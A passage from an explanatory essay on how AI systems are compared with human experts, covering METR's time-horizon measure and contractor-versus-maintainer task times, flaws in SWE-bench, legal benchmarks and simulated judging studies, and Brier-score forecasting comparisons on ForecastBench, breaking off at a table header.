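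The AI's early lead also depends partly on the person being new to the problem. Hume's applicants spent about an hour reading before they improved anything, but an engineer who had maintained the same program for a year could have started almost immediately.

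## Software tasks given to people who do not know the code

METR, the organisation behind RE-Bench, rates AI models by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since a model that succeeds usually takes much less time than a person. Most of the human times come from contractors who had never seen the code. If they came from people who already knew it, the model's horizon could be much shorter.

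### How METR computes the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person three seconds. Converting a data file from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A program scores every answer.

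Contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience attempted most of the longer tasks. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. METR's staff did the tasks that take less than a minute, and researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average.

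Each model attempts each task about eight times. The researchers then fit a curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here P is the AI model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch model with log h as the ability, log t as the difficulty and β as an adjustable slope, but the difficulty comes from how long people took, not from how often anyone failed.

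Kwa and colleagues also calculated the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, which was four to six times shorter than the length they complete half the time. If it is five times shorter, a model with a horizon of ten hours completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks. These percentages are averages over tasks that vary a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes and reports that it always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long and never solved another third.

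In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. By May the larger set was also becoming too easy for the best models, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

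METR published the newest estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish, or time horizon, doubles every 3.6 months. METR also added open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

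METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

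Those failures also make it hard to estimate a horizon for people. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors, they got a human horizon of only about 1.5 hours. They consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme had encouraged contractors to give up early on hard tasks and move on to tasks where they could earn money more easily. The figure would have put o3 ahead of people already in 2025, but Kwa and colleagues did not make that claim.

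### Contractors and maintainers

METR designed most of its tasks to need little context. To see what happens with ordinary work, Kwa and colleagues took five real issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from one of METR's own code repositories and split one in two, making six tasks. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers, who look after its code, needed to fix each one, and asked outside contractors to fix them as well. Maintainers then graded the solutions as they would a colleague's. Four of the six tasks have times for both groups.

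| Task | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Difference (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing-file error | 5 | 81 | 16 | 76 |
| Statistical correction | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 |
| Second half of the split issue | 5 | 69 | 14 | 64 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 19 | 88 |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because that contractor's statistical correction still needed changes before the maintainers could use it. One issue was split in two, and the contractor on the second half worked on a slightly different version of the task.

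Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) attempted the same issues. They succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. For example, adding the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models never managed it in 30 runs. So a model with a horizon of ten contractor-hours should complete about half of the real issues that would take a contractor ten hours. If contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a maintainer would finish each of those issues in about 0.6 to 2 hours.

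That conversion assumes that the ratio stays the same for long tasks, but the four tasks give little evidence for this. Three of them took a maintainer only five minutes, and METR has no contractor time for the one long task, which took a maintainer almost four hours. The differences between contractor and maintainer times in the table vary less than the ratios, so perhaps contractors needed about 80 extra minutes to learn the code, whatever the task. Assuming a fixed number of extra minutes gives very different results for long tasks than assuming a fixed ratio.

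| Contractor time | Maintainer time if contractors take 5 to 18 times as long | Maintainer time if contractors need 80 extra minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 7 to 24 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 10 hours | 0.6 to 2 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 40 hours | 2.2 to 8 hours | 38.7 hours |

Another small check by Kwa and colleagues suggests that learning unfamiliar code adds a fixed amount of time to a task. They timed contractors on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. The test's developers had estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Contractors averaged 33 minutes on the four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes that METR uses for that category. They took about as long as expected on the two tasks estimated at one to four hours.

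A fixed amount of extra time on each task could also help explain a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026). In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of contractors on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that the contractors often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That adds minutes to a task without making it much harder for a model.

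The time a newcomer needs to learn the code is unlikely to be wholly fixed, though, because a larger job usually involves more of the code. A task that takes a contractor ten hours would probably take a maintainer between 0.6 and 8.7 hours, and nobody has timed enough long tasks to narrow that range. The same uncertainty applies to the working week in the newest estimates.

METR replies that the model doesn't know the code either. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison as a measure of skill, because both sides start with the same instructions and the same unfamiliar code.

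Even so, not knowing the code may hinder contractors and models to different degrees. The contractors often didn't know the tools that METR's repository used, and one had to ask what "DVC" was (a program for managing data). The models didn't need to learn the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. A contractor therefore spent some of the 80 minutes on learning that a model could skip, which makes the task look harder than it was for the model.

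Contractor-hours are the right unit for choosing between a freelancer and a model for a self-contained job. They also work for tracking progress from one model to the next, as long as METR keeps recruiting similar people. A company that wants to know how much of its own engineers' work a model could take over needs maintainer-hours. Anyone forecasting when AI will automate research at an AI company also needs them, because the staff there know their own code. If contractors keep taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach any given number of maintainer-hours 8 to 15 months after they reach the same number of contractor-hours.

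A model may not stay new to a codebase. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work as a forecasting milestone partly because new employees typically become useful after about a month. A model that could handle a month-long task might learn the codebase while working, as a new employee does.

### AI tools for people who know the code

METR also tested how AI tools affect the speed of experienced maintainers. In early 2025 it recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks they planned to do anyway. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to save time, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

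This study compared the same people working with and without AI, so it does not show whether AI alone would outperform them. But its result fits the contractor experiment. A maintainer who can fix something in five minutes has little time to save, and could easily lose time explaining the job to a model and checking the result.

The 19% figure is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones in 4% less. Both intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. A re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates an overall speedup of 6%, with estimates of 5 to 25% for different kinds of task and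 developer.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those in the trial held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. A trial can't measure the benefit of AI on tasks developers never submit, and those were probably the tasks where it helped most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made the problem worse.

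Surveys give much higher figures. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and estimated that it increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered that the developers in 2025 had felt faster while working more slowly.

### Unclear tasks and faulty tests

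A newcomer to a codebase also has to work out what the task is. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, turned issues from 12 open-source projects into programming problems. The projects' developers had often discussed an issue at length, but the model gets only the original report and the code as it was before the fix. Its solution must pass hidden tests, some of which those developers wrote to go with their own fix.

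In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of these problems, with three checking each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the reviewers flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. In one problem, a user complains that a program ignores a setting. To pass, a solution has to display a warning that the setting is going away, worded exactly as the developers had agreed in a discussion the model could not see.

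OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the problems, including any that even one reviewer had seriously objected to, and selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. Some of that rise came from a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

An outside programmer would also have failed the problem about the warning. Models and newcomers share this difficulty, but the maintainers who had agreed on the wording would not have faced it. The benchmark also lacks a useful human baseline. The original human fixes score 100% because the developers wrote the tests to go with them, and OpenAI expected a typical engineer to score lower.

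OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Engineers examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features the description left out. In one case, the tests covered three separate bugs, but the description covered only one.

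That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set, even if the problems that OpenAI did not re-examine were all sound. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated the error rate at 5 to 10%. If nobody could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. Unclear descriptions make a task harder for both people and models, but they are much less of a handicap for a solver that has seen the answer. This gave the models an advantage over any programmer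 new to the project.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the test's 731 public problems are broken, although the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound problem would score only about 70%, so at least about 10 percentage points of the top score must have come from broken problems. This is possible because some broken problems have tests that accept incomplete solutions.

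### Would the maintainers accept it?

Even a fair set of tests covers only part of what maintainers want. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written solutions without telling them who had written what. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The maintainers would not have added about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests to their projects. Some broke other code or failed to fix the problem, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which an experienced maintainer would know.

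The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval gets a score of 50%. When maintainers' reviews replaced the automatic tests, the models' scores fell by an average of 35 points without this correction and 24 points with it. About a third of the apparent shortfall was due to maintainers being stricter, or less consistent, than the projects had been at the time.

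METR warns against reading the remaining 24 points as a human lead. Most human programmers revise their work after comments from reviewers, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human solutions. On the other hand, METR asked them to ignore the lack of new tests in the AI solutions, although a project would normally require them. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style, and newer models may need fewer instructions.

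METR suggests a future study comparing how long people and AI agents take to produce a finished solution, including review and revision. The reviewer's time would matter in such a comparison. In the experiment with METR's repository, maintainers spent an average of 3.5 minutes grading each submission, and three of the issues had taken them only five minutes to fix.

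## Legal work without an agreed right answer

METR's maintainers could disagree about whether a fix was good enough to accept, but they could run the program to test it. Legal answers usually can't be tested this way. Someone has to judge whether they are right, and two competent lawyers may read the same statute differently. Comparisons of AI with lawyers therefore depend heavily on who wrote the answer key and how graders applied it.

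### The bar exam percentile

An early claim about AI and law depended on who else took the test. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in most American states, and put this at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, kept the score but compared it with a different group of test-takers.

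| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People sitting the exam in February | about 90th | – |
| People sitting it in July | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Many people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score lower on average. The last row is the relevant one for a claim about lawyers, since only people who pass can practise. By that standard, GPT-4 did about as well on the exam as a typical new lawyer, which was remarkable in 2023 but well below the top tenth.

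GPT-4 did worst on the essays, the part of the exam where graders have to use judgement. Martínez also objected that its essays never went through the exam's official grading process, so even the 15th-percentile estimate is uncertain.

### Seven tasks from law firms

In February 2025, Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison closer to daily legal work. Large law firms supplied more than 500 sample questions and wrote a model answer to each, with the points that a correct response had to contain. An AI model marked each point as present or missing, and on most tasks the score was the share of points present. Vals AI checked the failing marks a second time.

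The human baseline came from "average" independent lawyers, whom a legal staffing company recruited for their skills in these tasks. They had two weeks, could not use generative AI, and got the same instructions and documents as the AI tools. Some of the documents were hundreds of pages long. The lawyers thought the work came from an ordinary client, so they had no reason to treat it as a contest.

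| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool | Gap (points) | Tools ahead of the lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% | 27 | 4 of 4 |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% | 25 | 4 of 4 |
| Analysing court transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% | 24 | 2 of 2 |
| Extracting data | 71.1% | 75.1% | 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Writing chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% | 0 | 0 of 3 |
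| Amending and reviewing contracts | 79.7% | 65.0% | −15 | 0 of 2 |
| Researching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% | −15 | 0 of 1 |

Comparing the best tool with the lawyers favors the AI side, because the lawyers' score is an average. On data extraction, the four tools averaged 70.4%, slightly below the lawyers. Vendors, unlike the lawyers, could also withdraw a product from any task before publication, and three did so for at least one task.

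The lawyers scored lower than the AI tools on document questions in large part because their answers were short. Asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, they correctly said that it could. They lost marks for omitting that the other side sometimes had time to fix the problem first, a detail every AI tool included. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers may have written so little because they did not know who would read the answer, what it was for or how much risk the client would accept. The AI tools lacked this information too, but they tend to write long answers, which are more likely to contain what the answer key requires.

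The AI and the lawyers lacked the same context, but this probably hurt the lawyers more. At work, a lawyer would know the client or could ask, and a client who wanted more detail could ask for it. The answer key is still defensible here, because a client who read only "yes" might end the contract too early and be sued.

Short answers do not explain the whole AI lead. One question about a transcript asked how many lawyers were present to represent Elizabeth Holmes, the former head of the blood-testing company Theranos. The second page lists three, and the human lawyers answered three. Twelve pages later, the transcript shows that two more lawyers, who had seemed to be there only for the company, also represented her. Only one AI tool found them. The right answer was five, and knowing more about the client would not have changed it.

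The lawyers' wins on two tasks also depended on the test conditions. For the research on company filings, the lawyers could use Google and the American regulator's search page, while the one AI tool left in the test may not have had access to every type of filing. For the contract work, Vals AI tested the tools' general assistants, not their features for marking up contracts. Access to all the filings and to those features might have narrowed both gaps.

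### Legal research and the price of a short answer

In October, a second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. This time an American law firm supplied the lawyers, who had experience doing research for clients. They again had two weeks and could use any research tool without generative AI, but nobody answered follow-up questions from the lawyers or the AI products.

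The lawyers scored 69% overall and the AI products 74 to 78%. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) concluded from this result that AI outperforms lawyers. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71% and Alexi's product 80%, according to the vendor's own press release on Business Wire. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) agreed that AI clearly "beat" the lawyers, but noted that key vendors were missing and that at least one major vendor had taken part and then kept its results private.

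Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. Leaving out a significant point reduces accuracy from 3 to 2 on a three-point scale, which lowers the total score by about 17 points out of 100. Writing far too much lowers it by 5. A complete but rambling answer therefore scores 95%, while a lawyer's answer that reaches the right conclusion scores 65% if it omits an exception, cites a weaker source than the model answer does, and strikes the grader as terse.

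Something like this seems to have happened on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers gave the basic definition and one court ruling, and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions in detail and scored 80 to 100%. The lawyers lost marks partly for brevity and partly because the graders found their chosen case a poor authority.

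Ambiguity can also lower the AI's score more than the lawyers'. Another question was about a buyer's rights in California "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers knew from experience that this was about selling securities, and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they either treated it as a real estate question or cited the wrong provisions. The lawyers were ahead on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI thinks they had an advantage where a question called for context or judgement.

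The lawyers also had fewer scores of zero, the mark for a wrong or missing answer, though some of the AI products' zeros came from technical failures. A client who mainly wants to avoid false answers might rank the lawyers and the AI products differently from one who wants the fullest answer, and a single average score can't reflect both preferences.

Vals AI reports that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers were ahead, they led by an average of 9. These figures imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, but the actual lead was between 5 and 9 points. The 31-point average may come from comparing the lawyers with the best AI answer to each question, which nobody could pick out in advance.

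### What the graders' agreement would show

At least two people graded each answer in the October report, and Vals AI averaged their marks. Averaging hides disagreement, because a 3 and a 1 give the same result as two 2s. Neither report states how often graders agreed, or how often the AI grader in the February report agreed with a human one. Some of the grading appears inconsistent. For example, ChatGPT did not attempt to answer a question about campaign contributions, yet the graders gave it an average of half a point "for unknown reasons". Vals AI also acknowledges that a legal research question does not always have one fully correct answer that someone can write in advance, especially when many sources would support the same point.

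Averaging over 200 questions removes most random disagreement between graders, but not a preference that they share. Two graders who mark against the same detailed model answer could agree perfectly and still undervalue the short answer that a client would prefer. High agreement is necessary for a precise score, but it does not show that the score measures the right thing.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a study by Cope and colleagues in which language models' grades on law exams correlated with professors' grades at up to 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. That is high, but it is the best result rather than the typical one. A high correlation also doesn't show that the marks themselves were close, since a grader who took ten points off every paper would still correlate perfectly with one who did not. Nor does the figure show how closely two professors would agree, because it compares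 a model with a professor.

### A war crimes appeal

Judging is the part of legal work where the right answer is most open to dispute. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave language models the same simulated cases that other researchers had given to American federal judges.

The first was an appeal by a general convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes. The question was whether the law required his help to be specifically directed at the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn, who designed the experiment, had varied whether the general was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or was unrepentant and mocked the court. They had also varied whether the precedent, an earlier decision in the file, supported upholding his conviction or reversing it. Thirty-one judges had each taken up to an hour to decide the case, and law students decided it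 in a later study.

The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction when the general was unrepentant, although his attitude was legally irrelevant. They did not reliably follow the precedent. GPT-4o, which decided the case 100 times, followed it more often, and the general's character did not affect its decisions. The difference was clearest when the general was remorseful and the precedent supported conviction. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

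However, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction about three times in four when the precedent pointed towards reversal. Those decisions were not necessarily mistakes, because the precedent was persuasive and not binding, but they may partly reflect a tendency to agree with the lower court. GPT-4o was also limited to summaries of the trial judgment, which was too long for it to read.

One comparison doesn't require an agreed right answer, because it checks whether each decision matches the reasons given for it. Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse the conviction but gave reasons for upholding it, while none of GPT-4o's decisions contradicted its reasoning. Whatever one thinks about discretion, a judge who accidentally votes the wrong way has made an error. But Posner and Saran point out that real judges have more than an hour, and three cases out of 31 could easily overstate how often judges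 make this error.

### A car accident with two possible laws

The second case was much more ordinary. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) took it from an experiment by Klerman and Spamann. A woman is badly injured in a car that her friend is driving, and her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law, as it stood in the case file, would cap it at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

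Some judges had to decide as a Wyoming court, which follows a firm rule of applying the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to decide as a South Dakota court, which follows a flexible standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters treated this as the state where both friends lived at the time, and the accident always happened in a different state.

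GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 of its runs, while 32 of the 61 judges (52%) did. The judges had 50 minutes and worked without the clerks and colleagues who would help them in a real case. The time limit did not constrain the model, which reads the whole file at once. The 200 runs are also more like one judge deciding repeatedly than like 200 different judges.

The size of GPT-5's lead depends on the kind of law. Under Wyoming's rule, 10 of 13 judges (77%) gave the expected answer, compared with 22 of 48 (46%) under South Dakota's standard. Most of the judges worked under the standard, where the answer key is weakest. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one right answer. The legal materials in the file let a judge consider several connections to each state, and even which state has the better law. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the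 medical treatment were all there.

Some departures from the key were mistakes on any view of judging, rather than thoughtful uses of discretion. In about 14 of the 26 departures under the standard, the judge wrote that the friends did not share a home state. In most of these cases, the driver's move after the accident had misled the judge, even though the law depends on where people lived when it happened. The time limit may have contributed, but GPT-4o, which had no time limit, made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions in an earlier version of the test.

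In two of the three departures under Wyoming's rule, judges invoked a public policy exception to avoid the cap. If these two and the other 12 departures under the standard were all legitimate, the judges were right in 46 of 61 cases, or 75%. On this reading, the most generous to the judges, GPT-5 would still lead by 25 points, down from 48.

### Judges as the answer key

Another way to test the result is to use the judges' own decisions as the answer key. The table below scores GPT-5 and the judges first against the expected legal answer, then against the decision of another judge who had the same law and accident location. The last column scores a hypothetical program that always answers "Nebraska". All the figures come from the published counts of decisions.

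| Answer key | GPT-5 | Judges | Always "Nebraska" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected answer, Wyoming rule | 100% | 77% | 62% |
| Expected answer, South Dakota standard | 100% | 46% | 52% |
| Another judge, Wyoming rule | 77% | 62% | 69% |
| Another judge, South Dakota standard | 46% | 56% | 69% |

Under the standard, two judges with the same legal question agreed 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin flips. GPT-5 agreed with the judges even less often, so its 54-point lead becomes a 10-point deficit when their decisions serve as the answer key. Because the judges were split, no solver could have scored above 69% against that key, however good its legal reasoning, and the program that reached 69% used no legal knowledge. A test that rewards agreement with experts who disagree this much can hardly distinguish legal skill from a habit that happens to match their answers.

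Under the rule, GPT-5 agreed with the judges more often than they agreed with one another. This is weak evidence because there were only 13 judges, but it fits the idea that a test measures something definite when there is a firm rule to apply.

Scores against the formal key can mislead as well. The older model GPT-4.1 gave the expected answer in 50% of cases, almost the same rate as the judges. It chose the friends' home state every time, which matched the key in every case under South Dakota's standard and in none under Wyoming's rule.

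### Whether following the rule is better judging

Anyone who thinks a judge's job is to apply the law as written can take GPT-5's 100% at face value. There are good reasons for this view. People need to know in advance what the law requires, and it seems unfair for an injured woman's compensation to depend on which judge hears her case. If the legislature has capped damages, a judge who avoids the cap is overruling elected lawmakers.

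Legal realists, who hold that judges do and often should look beyond formal rules, would see the same decisions differently. Judges chose Nebraska law in 69% of cases, although it was the expected answer in only 54%, perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny a disfigured victim full compensation. The numbers are too small to be sure of this motive. But in 2019, a year or two after the judges took part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap on damages as a violation of the right to a jury trial. If discretion is part of a judge's job, a test that marks every use of it as an error measures how closely judges follow one reading of the law.

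Posner argues that the law students also followed precedent and ignored the general's character, so if this made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, it would make the students better judges too. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument is weaker than it sounds, because students might well be better than judges at applying a precedent to a written file and worse at running a trial or weighing a witness's honesty. Their resemblance to GPT-4o on one narrow task shows that the task is a small part of judging, but not that the judges' departures from precedent were wise.

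Posner and Saran concede that there may be no objective standard for deciding who judged the war crimes case better. They contrast it with bail in New York, where the law allows judges to consider only whether a defendant is likely to flee. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that a statistical model predicted flight better than judges did, and estimated that relying on it could cut the number of people jailed by 41.9% without increasing crime. Some of the judges' apparent errors came from considering public safety, which the law excluded. Even so, researchers can check whether a prediction of flight was right, at least for defendants whom a judge releases.

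## Forecasts of events that nobody can be sure of

Researchers can find out whether a released defendant fled, but that alone doesn't show whether the prediction was good. Someone who gives a defendant a 20% chance of fleeing hasn't necessarily made a mistake if the defendant flees. To compare forecasters, testers have to score many probabilities together, and luck affects the scores of both people and AI.

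### Error that no forecaster can avoid

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the best strategy under this rule is to report the probability one really believes.

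If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and even a forecaster who knew the true probability could not get below it. The term (f − p)² is the avoidable error.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 50%, and one forecaster says 55% while another says 60%. Their expected scores are 0.2525 and 0.26, a difference of only 3%, although the second forecaster's avoidable error is four times as large. On more predictable events, the same avoidable errors would produce a larger percentage difference between the scores.

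| True chance | Forecasts | Expected scores | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 55% and 60% | 0.2525 and 0.2600 | 0.0075 | 1.03 |
| 80% | 85% and 90% | 0.1625 and 0.1700 | 0.0075 | 1.05 |
| 100% | 95% and 90% | 0.0025 and 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 4.00 |

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the chance term, so the difference is the same in every row. The ratio shrinks towards 1 as the events become less predictable. In the Rasch example, the difference changed with difficulty while the odds ratio stayed the same, so no single measure is reliable for every kind of test.

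Luck also makes a real difference between forecasters hard to detect. On events with a 50% chance, a forecaster who says 55% beats one who says 60% by 0.0575 on the Brier score when the event doesn't happen, and loses by 0.0425 when it does. The average advantage is 0.0075 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both answer the same questions, the expected difference reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after (1.96 × 0.05 / 0.0075)², or about 170 questions. If they answer different questions, luck affects their scores independently, so the standard deviation rises to about 0.112 and each forecaster needs about 850 questions.

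Even with that many questions, a test would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about twice as many questions. Both estimates assume that the outcomes are independent, which real events often are not.

### Superforecasters and models on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems answer 500 yes-or-no forecasting questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from public statistics, such as whether the Philippines would have more riots over a given 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions from forecasting websites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. *ForecastBench* (2024) explains that all the questions are still open when the forecasters answer, so no model can have seen the outcome in training.

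The two comparison groups were superforecasters, who had been highly accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and members of the public. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the researchers gave each participant 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, then combined the answers. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a recalculation of the benchmark's scores by a pseudonymous author, the 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024.

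For market questions, the superforecasters saw the market price from ten days earlier, which is roughly the probability that the website's users gave the event. AI systems on the main "tournament" leaderboard also get a ten-day-old price and may use any tools, including live searches. A separate baseline leaderboard covers models without tools or market prices.

The superforecasters answered questions from 2024 and the newest systems answer questions from 2026, so raw Brier scores might only show whose questions were easier. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) introduced a difficulty-adjusted score to address this. For a market question, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is subtracted from the forecaster's squared error.

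Suppose a person scores 0.18 on questions where the market scored 0.20, and an AI scores 0.06 on questions where the market scored 0.05. The AI's raw score looks three times as good. Subtracting the market's score gives the person −0.02 and the AI +0.01, so the person did better. When something happens that hardly anyone expected, the market scores badly too, so subtracting its score also removes some of the effect of bad luck.

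For dataset questions, which have no market price, a statistical model estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together, much as the Rasch model does. It compares people with new systems indirectly, through older models that answered some of the same questions as each. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, and that the relative performance of the two is "fully extrapolated".

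The adjustment seems to work fairly well. Dominus cites a simulation by the institute in which rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. Subtracting the market's error is neutral only if forecasters do equally well against the market on easy and hard questions, and Dominus found that they do better when the market is least certain. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

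### Parity and when it was due

In 2024 the public's median forecast ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every model. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, so AI had clearly outperformed the public.

Superforecasters were harder for AI to match. Bastani and colleagues mention a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. The institute made its own projections by extending the trend in the best models' scores in a straight line.

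| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI | Projected parity (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
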